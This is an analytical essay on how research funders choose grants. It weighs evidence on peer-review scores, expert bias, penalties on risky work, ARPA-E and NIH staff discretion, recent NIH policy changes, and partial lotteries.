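Kaltman and colleagues found that percentile scores did not predict citations. They also counted the papers that each investigator had published with NHLBI support in the five years before the review, and the citations to those papers. Both counts predicted how many citations the new grant would produce per dollar (p < 0.0001). The study of mental health grants had similar results, and in Hungary the impact factor of an applicant's earlier papers predicted later results far better than the experts' ratings did.

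These comparisons are unfair to the reviewers, because the funder chose the grants by score, not by record. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3 with applicants' records. If the funder picks the 17% of applicants with the best scores, the standard deviation of scores is less than half as large among the winners as among all applicants, while the standard deviation of records is only about 4% smaller. Range restriction therefore weakens the score as a predictor but barely affects the record.

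A strong record also predicts how much a laboratory will publish, which is different from how much a new grant will add. A scientist with twenty staff and three other grants will produce many papers regardless, and may acknowledge the new grant on some of them. A funder that chose purely by past output would probably get impressive publication lists, but might be paying for work that would have happened anyway.

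About four fifths of the association between scores and citations remained after Li and Agha controlled for applicants' past records, so panels seem to know something those records leave out. But that knowledge could be about the applicant rather than the research plan.

### A Dutch experiment that withheld the proposal

In 2018, the Dutch research council that runs the Veni program tested how much the research plan matters in the first round of its Vidi competition, which awards €800,000 to individual researchers (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024, *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*). The council recruited 41 extra panelists to score the same 182 social science and humanities applications as its 58 regular panelists. About half of the extra panelists received the full application, while the others saw only the CV and a one-paragraph summary of the research.

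Simsek and colleagues checked how often an extra panelist and a regular panelist agreed on which of two applications was better. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Score | Both read the proposal | One saw only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 58.9% | 55.2% |
| CV | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Proposal | 53.4% | 50.1% |
| Usefulness to society and the economy | 52.6% | 53.0% |

None of the differences between the columns is significant. Simsek and colleagues conclude that, at least at this stage, a funder would select similar candidates from CVs and summaries alone, and could save applicants and reviewers much work.

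The ranking test is too imprecise to support that conclusion by itself. The 3.7-point difference in overall agreement is about 40% of the 8.9 points by which agreement exceeded guessing. The p-value of 0.43 is consistent with a true loss of up to about 13 points.

Their second test is stronger evidence against a large effect from reading the proposal. They compared the scores that two panelists gave the same application, in units of each panelist's standard deviation. The average gap was 0.93 when both had read the proposal and, if anything, slightly smaller, at 0.89, when one had read only a summary. By a rough calculation, withholding the proposal could have widened the gap by about 0.05 at most. If the panelists with only a summary had scored at random, the gap would have grown by about 0.2.

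Low agreement about the proposals helps to explain these results. Two panelists who had read the same two proposals agreed on the better one only 53.4% of the time, so removing the proposal text couldn't reduce their agreement much.

The text may still have influenced the scores. A detailed plan might impress one reader and worry another, changing both scores without bringing them closer together. The proposals would then affect who wins, but the effect would depend on who read them. The experiment also gave every panelist at least a summary, so it tested the value of the detailed plan and not of the idea. Nobody compared either set of scores with later results.

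Relying on CVs and summaries could disadvantage unconventional scientists. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a study of the European Research Council, whose panels begin with a brief description of the research and the applicant's CV. The study found a bias against applicants with a history of very risky research, mostly at this early stage.

### Do specialists know more, or just favor their own field?

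A reviewer who works on the same problem as the applicant should be better able to judge the plan, but may also want more money for that line of work. Danielle Li tried to separate the two effects using almost 100,000 NIH applications. In an early draft of the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

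Strong applicants probably get cited more, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of panel members. Some had been cited by more "permanent" members, who serve four-year terms and have more influence than similarly qualified temporary members. If close reviewers are biased in an applicant's favor, being cited by more permanent members should help strong and weak applicants alike. If close reviewers are better informed, it should help strong applicants and hurt weak ones.

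The test needs a measure of quality for rejected applications too. Li matched the titles of applications to papers that the same applicant published too soon afterwards for the grant to have affected them, and counted the papers' citations. This works because R01 applicants often propose research that they have nearly completed. Reviewers were therefore partly judging existing results, which is easier than forecasting.

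Li found that each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality. But panels also distinguished better between strong and weak applications when a permanent member knew the applicant's work. The correlation Li used to measure this was more than 50% higher in those cases.

Close reviewers' knowledge helped slightly more than their bias hurt. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's later estimate that excluding these reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) states only that the benefits "weakly dominate" the harms. A funder that bars close reviewers to be fair would therefore lose little quality, if any.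 Since Li defined closeness by citations to the applicant, some of the reviewers' advantage may have come from knowing the applicant's earlier work.

*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) covers 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical research. The researchers followed the funded projects for at least five years and found that the scores, taken together, predicted later results weakly or not at all. They also measured expertise by comparing the text of each proposal with the reviewer's own publications. Only the scores of reviewers whose publications were among the closest quarter predicted results. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions, but their scores were no more predictive than those of other reviewers.

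For a close expert, each step down from one fifth of the ranking to the next went with 63% fewer citations. An effect that large is hard to believe, because four such steps, from the best fifth to the worst, would imply 98% fewer. The model corrects for the missing results of rejected proposals by assuming that a reviewer's workload affects funding decisions but is otherwise unrelated to a project's results. The contrast between experts and non-experts remained when Franzoni and colleagues dropped this correction, so it is more credible than the exact percentages.

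They also found that experts were more accurate than non-experts when they gave poor scores and less accurate when they gave top scores. If this holds elsewhere, funders should take experts' objections more seriously than their enthusiasm. Experts may overrate the importance of their own field or promote it deliberately, and the data don't show which.

An experiment at an American medical school found that reviewers' closeness to a proposal's subject made them score it more harshly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, asked 142 of the school's researchers to score 15 proposals each, randomly chosen from 150 on endocrine-related disease. They measured a reviewer's distance from a proposal by comparing its subject keywords with those of the reviewer's papers. The most distant reviewers gave scores about 0.9 points higher than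 the closest, on a scale from 1 to 10. Because the proposals were assigned at random, the gap can't be due to more distant reviewers getting better proposals.

The medical school concealed the applicants' names, whereas NIH reviewers know who is applying. Perhaps specialists see more flaws in a plan but are more generous when they recognize the applicant. The medical school's reviewers also had less to gain from steering money toward their own specialty, because the first round offered prizes of $2,500.

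None of these studies used random assignment to measure how expertise affects accuracy. An experiment that does is under way or recently finished. Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered a plan to randomly assign biomedical scientists to a project either close to or further from their own work, ask them to predict its publications, citations and other results, and compare their errors. The plan called for at least 490 predictions. The experiment was due to run until mid-March 2026, according to Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*. No results appear to have been published by early December.

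### Do reviewers mark down novel and risky work?

Boudreau and colleagues also report that reviewers penalized novelty. They defined a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. In their model, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

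The novelty penalty is much less certain than the study's finding about distance, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. Without control variables, the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20. The larger figure comes from a model with controls for individual keywords, the applicant's record and the proposal's format, fitted to at most 72 proposals. An estimate that grows tenfold with the choice of controls deserves caution, even if Boudreau and colleagues are right that the controls remove misleading differences between proposals. They also acknowledge that novel projects may have lower expected value, in which case the lower scores would be accurate.

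In *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, Gallo and Schmaling showed 605 experienced reviewers mock critiques of a proposal. Reviewers gave much worse scores, which also varied more, when the critique mentioned one of two risks: an investigator with little experience of leading research, or an approach without pilot studies. Both make failure more likely without making success more valuable, so a reviewer who maximized expected benefit would also lower the score. The experiment therefore does not show that reviewers fear risk too much.

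Group discussion may add to the penalty. Wang cites Lane and colleagues (2022) as finding that one reviewer's negative information carries disproportionate weight. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, describes field experiments with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. The evaluators scored a project, saw other scores and could then revise their own. They were more likely to lower their score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Whether the other scores came from people in a similar field made no measurable difference.

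An invented example shows why this hurts controversial proposals. Three reviewers each give one proposal 6 out of 10, and they give another 9, 6 and 3, so both average 6. Each reviewer then moves a third of the way toward the average of the other two if it is lower, but only a tenth of the way if it is higher. The first proposal stays at 6. In the second, the 9 falls to 7.5 and the 3 rises only to 3.45, so the average drops to 5.65. Near a payline, that could be enough to lose the grant. If novel work divides reviewers more than conventional work does, it will lose points this way more often.

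Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied NIH grant renewals on a larger scale, using four measures of risk: whether a grant led to extreme outcomes, whether its papers disrupted earlier work, whether the investigator had moved away from previous topics, and whether the research stood out from the rest of the field. On all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, after controls for the investigator, institution and grant. The gap was larger for new investigators. An earlier version of the study covered 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, according to Azoulay's 2023 essay for Brookings.

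It is harder to say how much of this is a mistake by reviewers. Risky projects fail more often, and a panel may reasonably decline to renew one that has failed. A scientist who has changed direction may also prefer to apply for a new grant rather than renew the old one. Azoulay's essay recommends using the NIH's records of rejected applications to check whether the penalty also appears when scientists first apply, and testing possible reforms in randomized trials.

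Journals seem to treat novelty differently. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) studied submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in a manuscript's references. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 6.5 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Reviewers did not disagree more about the novel manuscripts, which suggests that novel work does not always divide reviewers. However, researchers usually submit a manuscript only after the research has worked, so the journals' reviewers did not have to guess whether an unusual idea would succeed.

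### Why review before the work discourages risk

*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it* (Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, 2021) explains how grant panels and journals can favor different projects even if no reviewer dislikes risk. In the paper's model, a result is more valuable the more it changes what scientists believe. An investigator who holds an unpopular belief expects the results to change people's minds, but a panel that holds the popular belief does not expect them to.

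Suppose that most scientists give a bold hypothesis a 10% chance of being true, while the investigator gives it 60%. The alternative project addresses an open question on which everyone is at 50%. One way to measure how much a result changes someone's beliefs is in bits:

surprise = −log₂(probability the person had given to that result)

| | Bold hypothesis | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise to most scientists if true | 3.32 bits | 1 bit |
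| Surprise to most scientists if false | 0.15 bits | 1 bit |
| Average surprise the investigator expects | 2.05 bits | 1 bit |
| Average surprise the panel expects | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |

The investigator values the bold project at 0.6 × 3.32 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 2.05 and prefers it to the open question. The panel values it at 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 and prefers the open question. If journals review the finished work, the investigator has a reason to try the bold project, because a positive result will impress them, but the project may never begin if a panel has to approve it first.

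The example assumes that the study will settle the question, that the investigator knows what others believe, and that the two projects cost the same and matter equally. It also assumes that reviewers learn nothing from the proposal, which is the most doubtful assumption because applicants write proposals to persuade, often with preliminary data. If a proposal raised the panel's estimate from 10% to 40%, the panel would expect 0.97 bits of information from the bold project, almost as much as from the open question. Reviewers might also value a project by how much it would change their colleagues' beliefs instead of their own. A reviewer who privately shared the investigator's belief would then support the bold project.

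The panel in this model is right to reject the bold project if the hypothesis really has a 10% chance of being true, because the project is then worth 0.47 bits on average. Investigators choose which ideas to propose, so they probably tend to propose the ones they are too optimistic about. A funder should want more bold projects only if investigators' unusual beliefs are right more often than panels expect.

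Funders could ask reviewers to separate the value of success from its likelihood. Bento et al. (2025) registered a field experiment, *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, with a form that does this. Reviewers list a project's possible outcomes, rate the value of each from 0 to 10 and estimate its probability. The researchers multiply each value by its probability and add up the products. They planned to compare the resulting ranking with one based on ordinary scores, but the registration contains no results. The last of a proposal's four reviewers to enter the study always gets the new form, which is a weakness because reviewers who respond late may differ from the others.

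### Funding that tolerates failure

A funder can also encourage risk by giving scientists more time before it judges them. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, with NIH-funded scientists. The institute appoints investigators for five years without holding them to a particular project, tends to be lenient at the first renewal, and phases out its support if it ends an appointment. NIH grants are usually shorter, are tied to a proposed project and are harder to renew after a failure.

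The study compared 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes investigators before the appointment, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that the appointment led investigators to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations. The investigators also produced more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, and moved into new topics more often. This is what we would expect if they were taking more risks.

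Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work. But besides tolerating failure, the institute provided generous funding and prestige, either of which could have improved the investigators' work. Its reviewers may also have chosen people whose careers were about to take off, even though their earlier publications did not show it. In that case, the reviewers would have judged people well, and the study would overstate the benefit of the longer, more forgiving terms. A funder could isolate that benefit by choosing scientists in the usual way and then randomly assigning longer terms to some of them, with the same funding per year for everyone.

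## Do program managers choose better than panels?

Another way to fund riskier work is to let one person choose it. Some government agencies give a program manager that power, and the NIH and the NSF have recently given their staff more say. There is little evidence that program managers choose better than panels. At the US energy research agency, staff overruled the reviewers in about half of their choices. Researchers detected no loss as a result, but their study was too small to rule one out. At the NIH, young scientists whom staff passed over later won more grants than the ones staff funded in their place.

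### The ARPA model

The model comes from DARPA, the US defense research agency, which supported early work behind the internet and GPS. DARPA hires scientists and engineers as program managers for a few years and lets them decide which proposals to fund. The managers may ask for outside opinions but don't have to follow them. The United States has copied the model for energy (ARPA-E, 2009) and health (ARPA-H, 2022). The United Kingdom opened its own version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), in 2023.

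ARPA-E is the most useful case because it also collects outside reviews (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*). A new program director (the agency's term for a program manager) first designs a program around a technical target. One early program aimed for electric-car batteries at $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical system cost $800 to $1,200. The director invites short concept papers, encourages some applicants to write full proposals, and sends those to outside reviewers. Applicants can reply to the reviews. The director then recommends projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees. Directors serve renewable three-year terms, so they have little reason to build a record of safe choices.

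Program managers continue to oversee projects after selecting them. Each project has negotiated milestones, and staff can change its budget and timeline or end it. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) examine these options in *Know when to fold ‘em*. Most public funders largely leave their grantees alone.

A program manager with no talent for choosing projects can still improve results by stopping failing ones early. Suppose a funder has $20 million for projects that cost $2 million each, and three in ten succeed whoever picks them. The funder can pay for ten projects and expect three successes. If a manager can identify and stop five of every seven failures halfway through, the average cost falls to $1.5 million per project. The funder can then pay for about 13 projects and expect about four successes.

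DARPA's famous results are weak evidence that its managers choose projects well, because the managers may instead have been better at defining problems or stopping bad projects, and because admirers mention the internet more often than the programs that failed. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) concluded that the program directors' independence is essential to the agency's success, but the committee relied partly on the views of present and former staff and had no version of ARPA-E without independent directors for comparison. A funder could separate the effect of choosing projects from the effect of managing them by selecting some by review score and others by a manager's choice, then assigning them all to managers who chose none of them.

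### What ARPA-E's directors chose

Goldstein and Kearney obtained the review scores of 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015. Proposals had three reviews on average, with scores from 1 to 5 (best), and the agency selected 31% of the proposals. For each program, they identified the proposals that would have won if the agency had selected the same number by average score alone. For example, the battery program selected 9 of its 74 proposals, so the reviewers' choices were the nine with the highest averages. They called a proposal "promoted" if the program director selected it even though its average score was too low to be among the reviewers' choices.

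Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. If directors had ignored the scores, about 69% would have been. Directors therefore gave the reviews some weight, but not much. An extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 percentage points if the agency had followed the ranking.

When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to pick the one that had divided the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with scores of 5, 3.5 and 2 was about 21 percentage points more likely to be selected than one with 3.5 from all three reviewers. This result was no longer statistically significant when they dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews. A related finding was more robust. A high top score helped a proposal even after they accounted for its median and lowest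 scores, while a low bottom score did no measurable harm.

Goldstein and Kearney connect this to a culture of risk-taking that staff described in interviews, but a director with no preference for risk could produce the same pattern. Such a director might trust whichever reviewer seems best informed and fund a proposal only if that reviewer gave it at least 4. The director would then never fund the proposal with three scores of 3.5, but would fund the one with 5, 3.5 and 2 a third of the time if each reviewer were equally likely to seem best informed.

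Several directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments, so Goldstein and Kearney also looked for 15 adjectives in the written reviews. "Creative" was the only one that predicted selection beyond the average score. If one of three reviewers used it, the proposal's chance of selection rose by about 13 percentage points. But the word appeared in only 2% of reviews, and with 15 words to test, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one would show a link this strong by luck. "Innovative" and "novel" had no clear effect after accounting for the score.

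ARPA-E reviewers who called a proposal "risky" scored it higher than other reviewers did. This is surprising, given the experiments in which reviewers scored risky proposals lower. ARPA-E had asked for "high-risk concepts with potentially high-payoff", which may have changed what its reviewers rewarded. If so, a funder could get some of the benefit of the ARPA model by giving an ordinary panel different instructions.

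### Did the promoted projects do worse?

The table compares promoted projects with the others, adjusting for program, type of organization and initial budget. The margins of error come from the standard errors Goldstein and Kearney report.

| Outcome | All projects | Difference for promoted projects | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points | −20 to +9 |
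| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | −20 to +25 |
| Commercial progress, such as private investment | 32% | +3.1 points | −14 to +20 |

Goldstein and Kearney ran 15 comparisons, using five outcomes and three definitions of "promoted". Promoted projects did worse in two of them, both covering projects whose lowest score was poor. These projects were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three outcomes. One or two such results among 15 comparisons could easily be due to chance.

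They conclude that the directors' choices had no significant tradeoff in short-term performance. This is accurate, but the margins of error are wide. If ARPA-E's reviews predicted results about as weakly as NIH scores do (a correlation of 0.09), promoted projects would be around 7 percentage points less likely to produce a publication. A study of this size would fail to detect a gap that large more than four times out of five.

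The outcomes also have little to do with the reason for giving directors this power. ARPA-E exists to transform the energy system, which takes decades, and its oldest projects had started only six years before the data ended. Goldstein and Kearney also found no difference in highly cited papers or in the amount of private funding, but a sample of 165 young projects will contain very few major successes. (Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, as the paper discloses.)

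A bigger problem is that the directors approved every project in the comparison. The reviewers agreed with them about one group and disagreed about the other, so the comparison tests whether reviewers' opinions help predict which approved projects succeed. To learn whether directors choose better than reviewers, we would need outcomes for the proposals that reviewers liked and directors rejected, which Goldstein and Kearney didn't have.

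### The fellows whom NIH staff passed over

*Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020) includes outcomes for applicants whom reviewers favored but staff rejected. It covers 14,276 people who applied for the F32, an NIH postdoctoral fellowship, between 1996 and 2008. Study sections scored the applications, but staff often departed from the ranking. Only about one applicant in ten was in a funding round where the institute followed the scores exactly.

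For each institute and round, Ginther and Heggeness counted the fellowships awarded and set the cutoff at that number in the ranking. Staff "skipped" applicants who made the cutoff but got no fellowship, and "reached" for applicants who missed it but got one. The sample sizes imply about 1,270 people in each group, so staff discretion decided roughly one fellowship in seven.

They then matched applicants with similar backgrounds and compared their chances of winning an NIH research grant at least four years after applying. About 20% of the fellows and 12% of the other applicants eventually won an R01. The table gives differences in percentage points.

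| Comparison | Any NIH research grant | R01 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached, compared with skipped | −5.1 | −4.7 |
| Reached, compared with fellows funded in order | −5.0 | −3.8 |
| Reached, compared with other rejected applicants | +7.1 | +7.8 |
| Skipped, compared with other rejected applicants | +8.5 | +8.3 |

The first row is the strongest evidence against staff discretion. The applicants staff chose had the benefit of a fellowship, yet they still did worse than the applicants passed over for them. Ginther and Heggeness conclude that discretion led the NIH to choose less productive scientists.

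That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. When they repeated the analysis with a second matching method, the R01 gap between reached and skipped applicants shrank to 3.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Skipped applicants may also have done well for reasons other than poor choices by staff. Someone who turned down the fellowship for a better offer might appear in the data as skipped, and staff may have passed over people who already had other support. Staff were also supposed to consider whether the research fitted the institute's priorities, which a count of later grants doesn't measure.

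Later grants are a biased measure of whether panels or staff choose better, because NIH panels also score the applications for those grants and may repeat the earlier panels' mistakes.

The last row of the table is better evidence that the scores predict something. Neither the skipped applicants nor the other rejected applicants received a fellowship, so the money can't explain why skipped applicants were 8.3 percentage points more likely to win an R01. But the score itself might explain part of the difference, because applicants learn their scores and a good one may encourage a young scientist to keep trying. Skipped applicants submitted an average of 0.66 more research grant applications each than other rejected applicants.

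### Why the findings differ

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Goldstein and Kearney compared promoted projects with projects that both the director and the reviewers had liked. The equivalent comparison for the fellowships, in the second row of the table, shows a gap of 4 or 5 points. A gap of that size at ARPA-E would be well within the margins of error.

Li and Agha's results seem to favor staff more clearly, since the roughly 1% of R01s that staff funded from the worse half of the scale did unusually well. But modest judgment can look impressive when staff make few exceptions. Suppose staff's private ratings of proposals correlate at 0.2 with later results. If they fund the best 24% of a pool, about the share of lower-scored fellowship applicants they chose, those proposals' later results will average 0.26 standard deviations above the pool's. If they fund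 only the best 1%, the average will be 0.53 above. The success of a few exceptions is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if staff made most of the decisions.

The staff also had different jobs. ARPA-E's directors are technical specialists who choose projects for a program they designed and will manage. Fellowship staff chose people early in their careers, usually in a meeting with colleagues, for awards of about $60,000. Ginther and Heggeness say that institutes use more discretion on fellowships partly because a mistake costs little. Staff may also take less care over small awards, although neither study measured this.

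Directors may also have good reasons to pass over a better proposal. Suppose two proposals take the same approach to a problem, and the approach has a 40% chance of working. A third takes an unrelated approach with a 30% chance. Funding the first two gives a 40% chance that something works, since they will succeed or fail together. Funding one of them and the third raises the chance to 58% (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). Reviewers who see only a few proposals each can't make this calculation, but ARPA-E's directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they tried to cover several approaches. A project chosen this way may be the right choice even if it does worse than the one it replaced would have done.

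Discretion can also favor applicants with connections. *Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,488 applications to a 2017 competition in Kazakhstan, where anonymous experts scored the proposals and panels of local science managers made the final decisions. The experts' scores did little to explain who won. The most important factor was how close the applicant's organization was to the decision-makers.

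### The NIH and NSF give their staff more power

In November 2025 the NIH adopted a Unified Funding Strategy, under which its institutes "must not rely" on paylines (NIH, 2025). Staff have to consider the written reviews as well as the scores, along with the institute's priorities, the investigator's career stage and existing NIH funding, and the geographic spread of grants. About half of the institutes had previously set paylines (NIH, 2025).

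In August 2026 the NIH went further and proposed to stop reporting overall scores and percentiles. Panels would score applications as before, but applicants, program staff, institute directors and advisory councils would see a category instead: "most competitive" for the top 25%, "competitive" for the next 25%, and "not discussed" for the rest. Staff would still see the written critiques and each assigned reviewer's ratings on the separate criteria. The NIH made the categories large so that they would not become new paylines, according to its *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026).

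The public comment period closed on October 13. The NIH has promised to publish an analysis of the comments, but it does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

Staff already have more choice under temporary rules that the NIH introduced after a government shutdown in late 2025. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extends these rules to the January 2027 funding round. Most panels discuss only the top 30–35% of applications, but staff can also fund the middle third, which panels label "competitive but not discussed". In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026), the pseudonymous NIH reviewer DrugMonkey suspects that the NIH in effect already selects grants the way the August proposal intends. In fiscal year 2025, the institutes funded nearly all applications only up to the 4th percentile, compared with about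 the 9th in earlier years.

In December 2025, the NSF cut the number of reviews it requires. Its program officers already had more freedom than the NIH's. The change saves reviewers' time but makes the average score less reliable. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.24, the British figure, going from three reviews to two would lower the reliability of the average from 0.49 to 0.39. Program officers would then have more reason to depart from the average but fewer reviews to inform their decisions.

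### False precision and accountability

The NIH mainly argues that scores look more precise than they are. In an August webinar, NIH (2026) officials said that applications with similar scores are hard to tell apart and that an average hides disagreement. Jon Lorsch, who oversees the NIH's outside grants, described two applications that both end up with an overall score of 30. Reviewers of the first all gave it a 3 initially, while reviewers of the second gave it 1, 3 and 6. Nora Volkow, director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, said her institute had long funded applications out of score order, partly because many of the best-scored ones repeated work it already supported.

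Volkow also said that the institute had compared stimulus grants just beyond its cutoff with regular grants and found no difference, which she took as a sign that scores do not predict success. But this comparison, like the NHLBI's study of stimulus grants, provides little information about applications further beyond the cutoff.

The evidence supports the NIH's argument when differences in score are small, but not when they are large. In Li and Agha's main model, a grant at the 14th percentile is predicted to receive about 3% fewer citations than one at the 12th, which is reasonable to ignore. A grant at the 25th is predicted to receive about 32% fewer than one at the 1st, yet the proposed system would put both in the same category. If the NIH can fund 13% of applications and staff pick at random from the top 25%, the average percentile of the funded grants will worsen from 6.5 to 12.5.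 That corresponds to about 9% fewer citations, so staff's judgment would have to improve citations by at least that much to make up for the missing scores.

The NIH could deal with Lorsch's objection by reporting the spread of the scores alongside the average. If the NIH withholds the overall score, staff may build their own "shadow rankings" from the written critiques, as Marcum (2026) warns in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*. These would be less consistent than the panel's ranking, and nobody outside the agency could check them. Reviewers would probably adapt too. DrugMonkey wonders whether they should start describing proposals in the administration's favorite terms, now that a good score no longer secures funding.

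Other critics worry more about who will use the new freedom. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) argues that peer review would become an eligibility screen, and that Congress and the public would find it harder to see when funding decisions depart from reviewers' judgment. KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power* quotes Jenna Norton, an NIH program officer, who fears that if the agency ignores peer review, "the political appointee gets to make the final call". An NIH spokesperson replied that peer review would remain the cornerstone of funding decisions.

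The critics' concern has some basis. Lorsch called the strategy "an NIH-developed approach", but the policy's only footnote cites an August 2025 executive order that gave political appointees a role in reviewing grants. NOTUS's *‘Graveyard for Grants’* reports that political reviews have held up hundreds of NIH awards that senior leaders had already approved. *NIH Directors Decide, Except When HHS Says No*, from the former-NIH newsletter formernih, complains that the webinar never mentioned these reviews, which reportedly check applications for 235 disfavored terms.

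Institutes may fund proposals out of ranked order because federal regulations make reviewers' recommendations "advisory only", as the Good Science Project points out in defending institutes that do so. But in the ARPA model, a named specialist chooses a project and then has to manage it. An NIH program officer's recommendation passes through several layers of officials, and a rejected applicant may never learn which of them objected. Evidence that ARPA-E's directors choose reasonably well would not show that political appointees who screen grants for forbidden words do too.

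If the NIH does withhold scores, staff would choose without knowing the panel's ranking, so researchers could compare the two more fairly than before. The NIH would have to release the scores afterwards and follow the applicants whom staff turned down. Ginther and Heggeness propose a stronger test, in which the NIH would randomly assign study sections to one of three rules. Under the first, staff would choose freely. Under the second, they would have to document every departure from the scores. Under the third, the NIH would draw the winners at random from the applications with the best scores.

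## Would a lottery or a single reviewer's override choose as well?

A funder that draws grants by lot gives up whatever its reviewers' scores could have predicted. A formula that animal breeders and personnel psychologists have long used gives the size of the loss:

gain over a random draw = validity × selection intensity × standard deviation of outcomes

Validity is the correlation between scores and outcomes across all applicants. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the winners' average score is above the average for all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and the funder funds the top-scoring 20%, the intensity is 1.40.

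With a validity of 0.1, the gain is 0.1 × 1.40 = 0.14 standard deviations, which moves the average funded project from the 50th percentile of outcomes to about the 56th. With a validity of 0.4, the gain is 0.56, and the average project reaches about the 71st percentile. The correlation among funded NIH grants is close to 0.1, but range restriction probably lowers it, so the validity for all applicants may well be between 0.1 and 0.4.

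### Is the gain worth the cost of the competition?

In fiscal year 2025 the NSF collected 197,242 reviews of 43,532 proposals and made 8,377 competitive awards, according to the summary page for NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request*. That is about 5.2 proposals and 24 reviews per award. If a proposal took 20 working days to write and a review took one, the competition would use about 127 working days of scientists' time per award, with about four fifths of it coming from applicants.

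Whether the competition is worth the work depends on the size of the grant. The standard deviation of citations in Li and Agha's data was about twice the mean. If the value of research is spread as unevenly, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations equals about 28% of an average grant's output. That gain exceeds the work spent on the competition only if the grant supports more than about 450 days of work (127 / 0.28), or roughly two years of one person's time. With a validity of 0.4, the break-even point falls to about 115 days. These figures are rough, and they ignore anything scientists learn from writing a proposal. But they suggest that a lottery makes most sense for small grants, where the work of choosing is large relative to the grant.

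The effort that goes into proposals also depends on how hard scientists compete. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2018) model scientists who put effort into proposals to signal that their projects are valuable. In their model, when few proposals win, the effort needed to stand out approaches the value of the research.

A draw among the better proposals weakens this pressure. Suppose a grant is worth 200 days of work to a scientist, and a funder admits 50 applicants to a draw for ten grants. A place in the draw is worth 40 days, so nobody should spend more than that to get one. If the funder's budget is halved and only five grants remain, a place is worth 20 days and applicants should spend less time on their proposals. In an ordinary competition, winning would still be worth 200 days. As of 2018, Gross and Bergstrom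 knew of no study that had compared the efficiency of the two systems in practice.

### How much chance to allow, and when

Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, two of the scientists behind the study of 102,740 NIH grants, proposed a modified lottery in 2016. Reviewers would identify the excellent proposals, and the funder would draw the winners from among them. They called the existing system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". Such partial lotteries differ in how much they leave to chance, and the formula shows what each version gives up:

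| How the funder picks 20% of applicants | Selection intensity | Gain if validity is 0.1 | Gain if validity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-scored 20% | 1.40 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| The best 15%, plus a draw among the next 10% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| A draw among the better-scored half | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| A draw among all but the worst fifth | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.14 |
| A draw among everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

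A small lottery among proposals near the funding line lowers quality almost not at all, but a lottery among the better half loses more than 40% of the gain. The table is based on the assumption that outcomes improve steadily with scores. If reviewers are mainly good at spotting seriously flawed proposals, a lottery with a low threshold for entry keeps more of the gain than the table shows.

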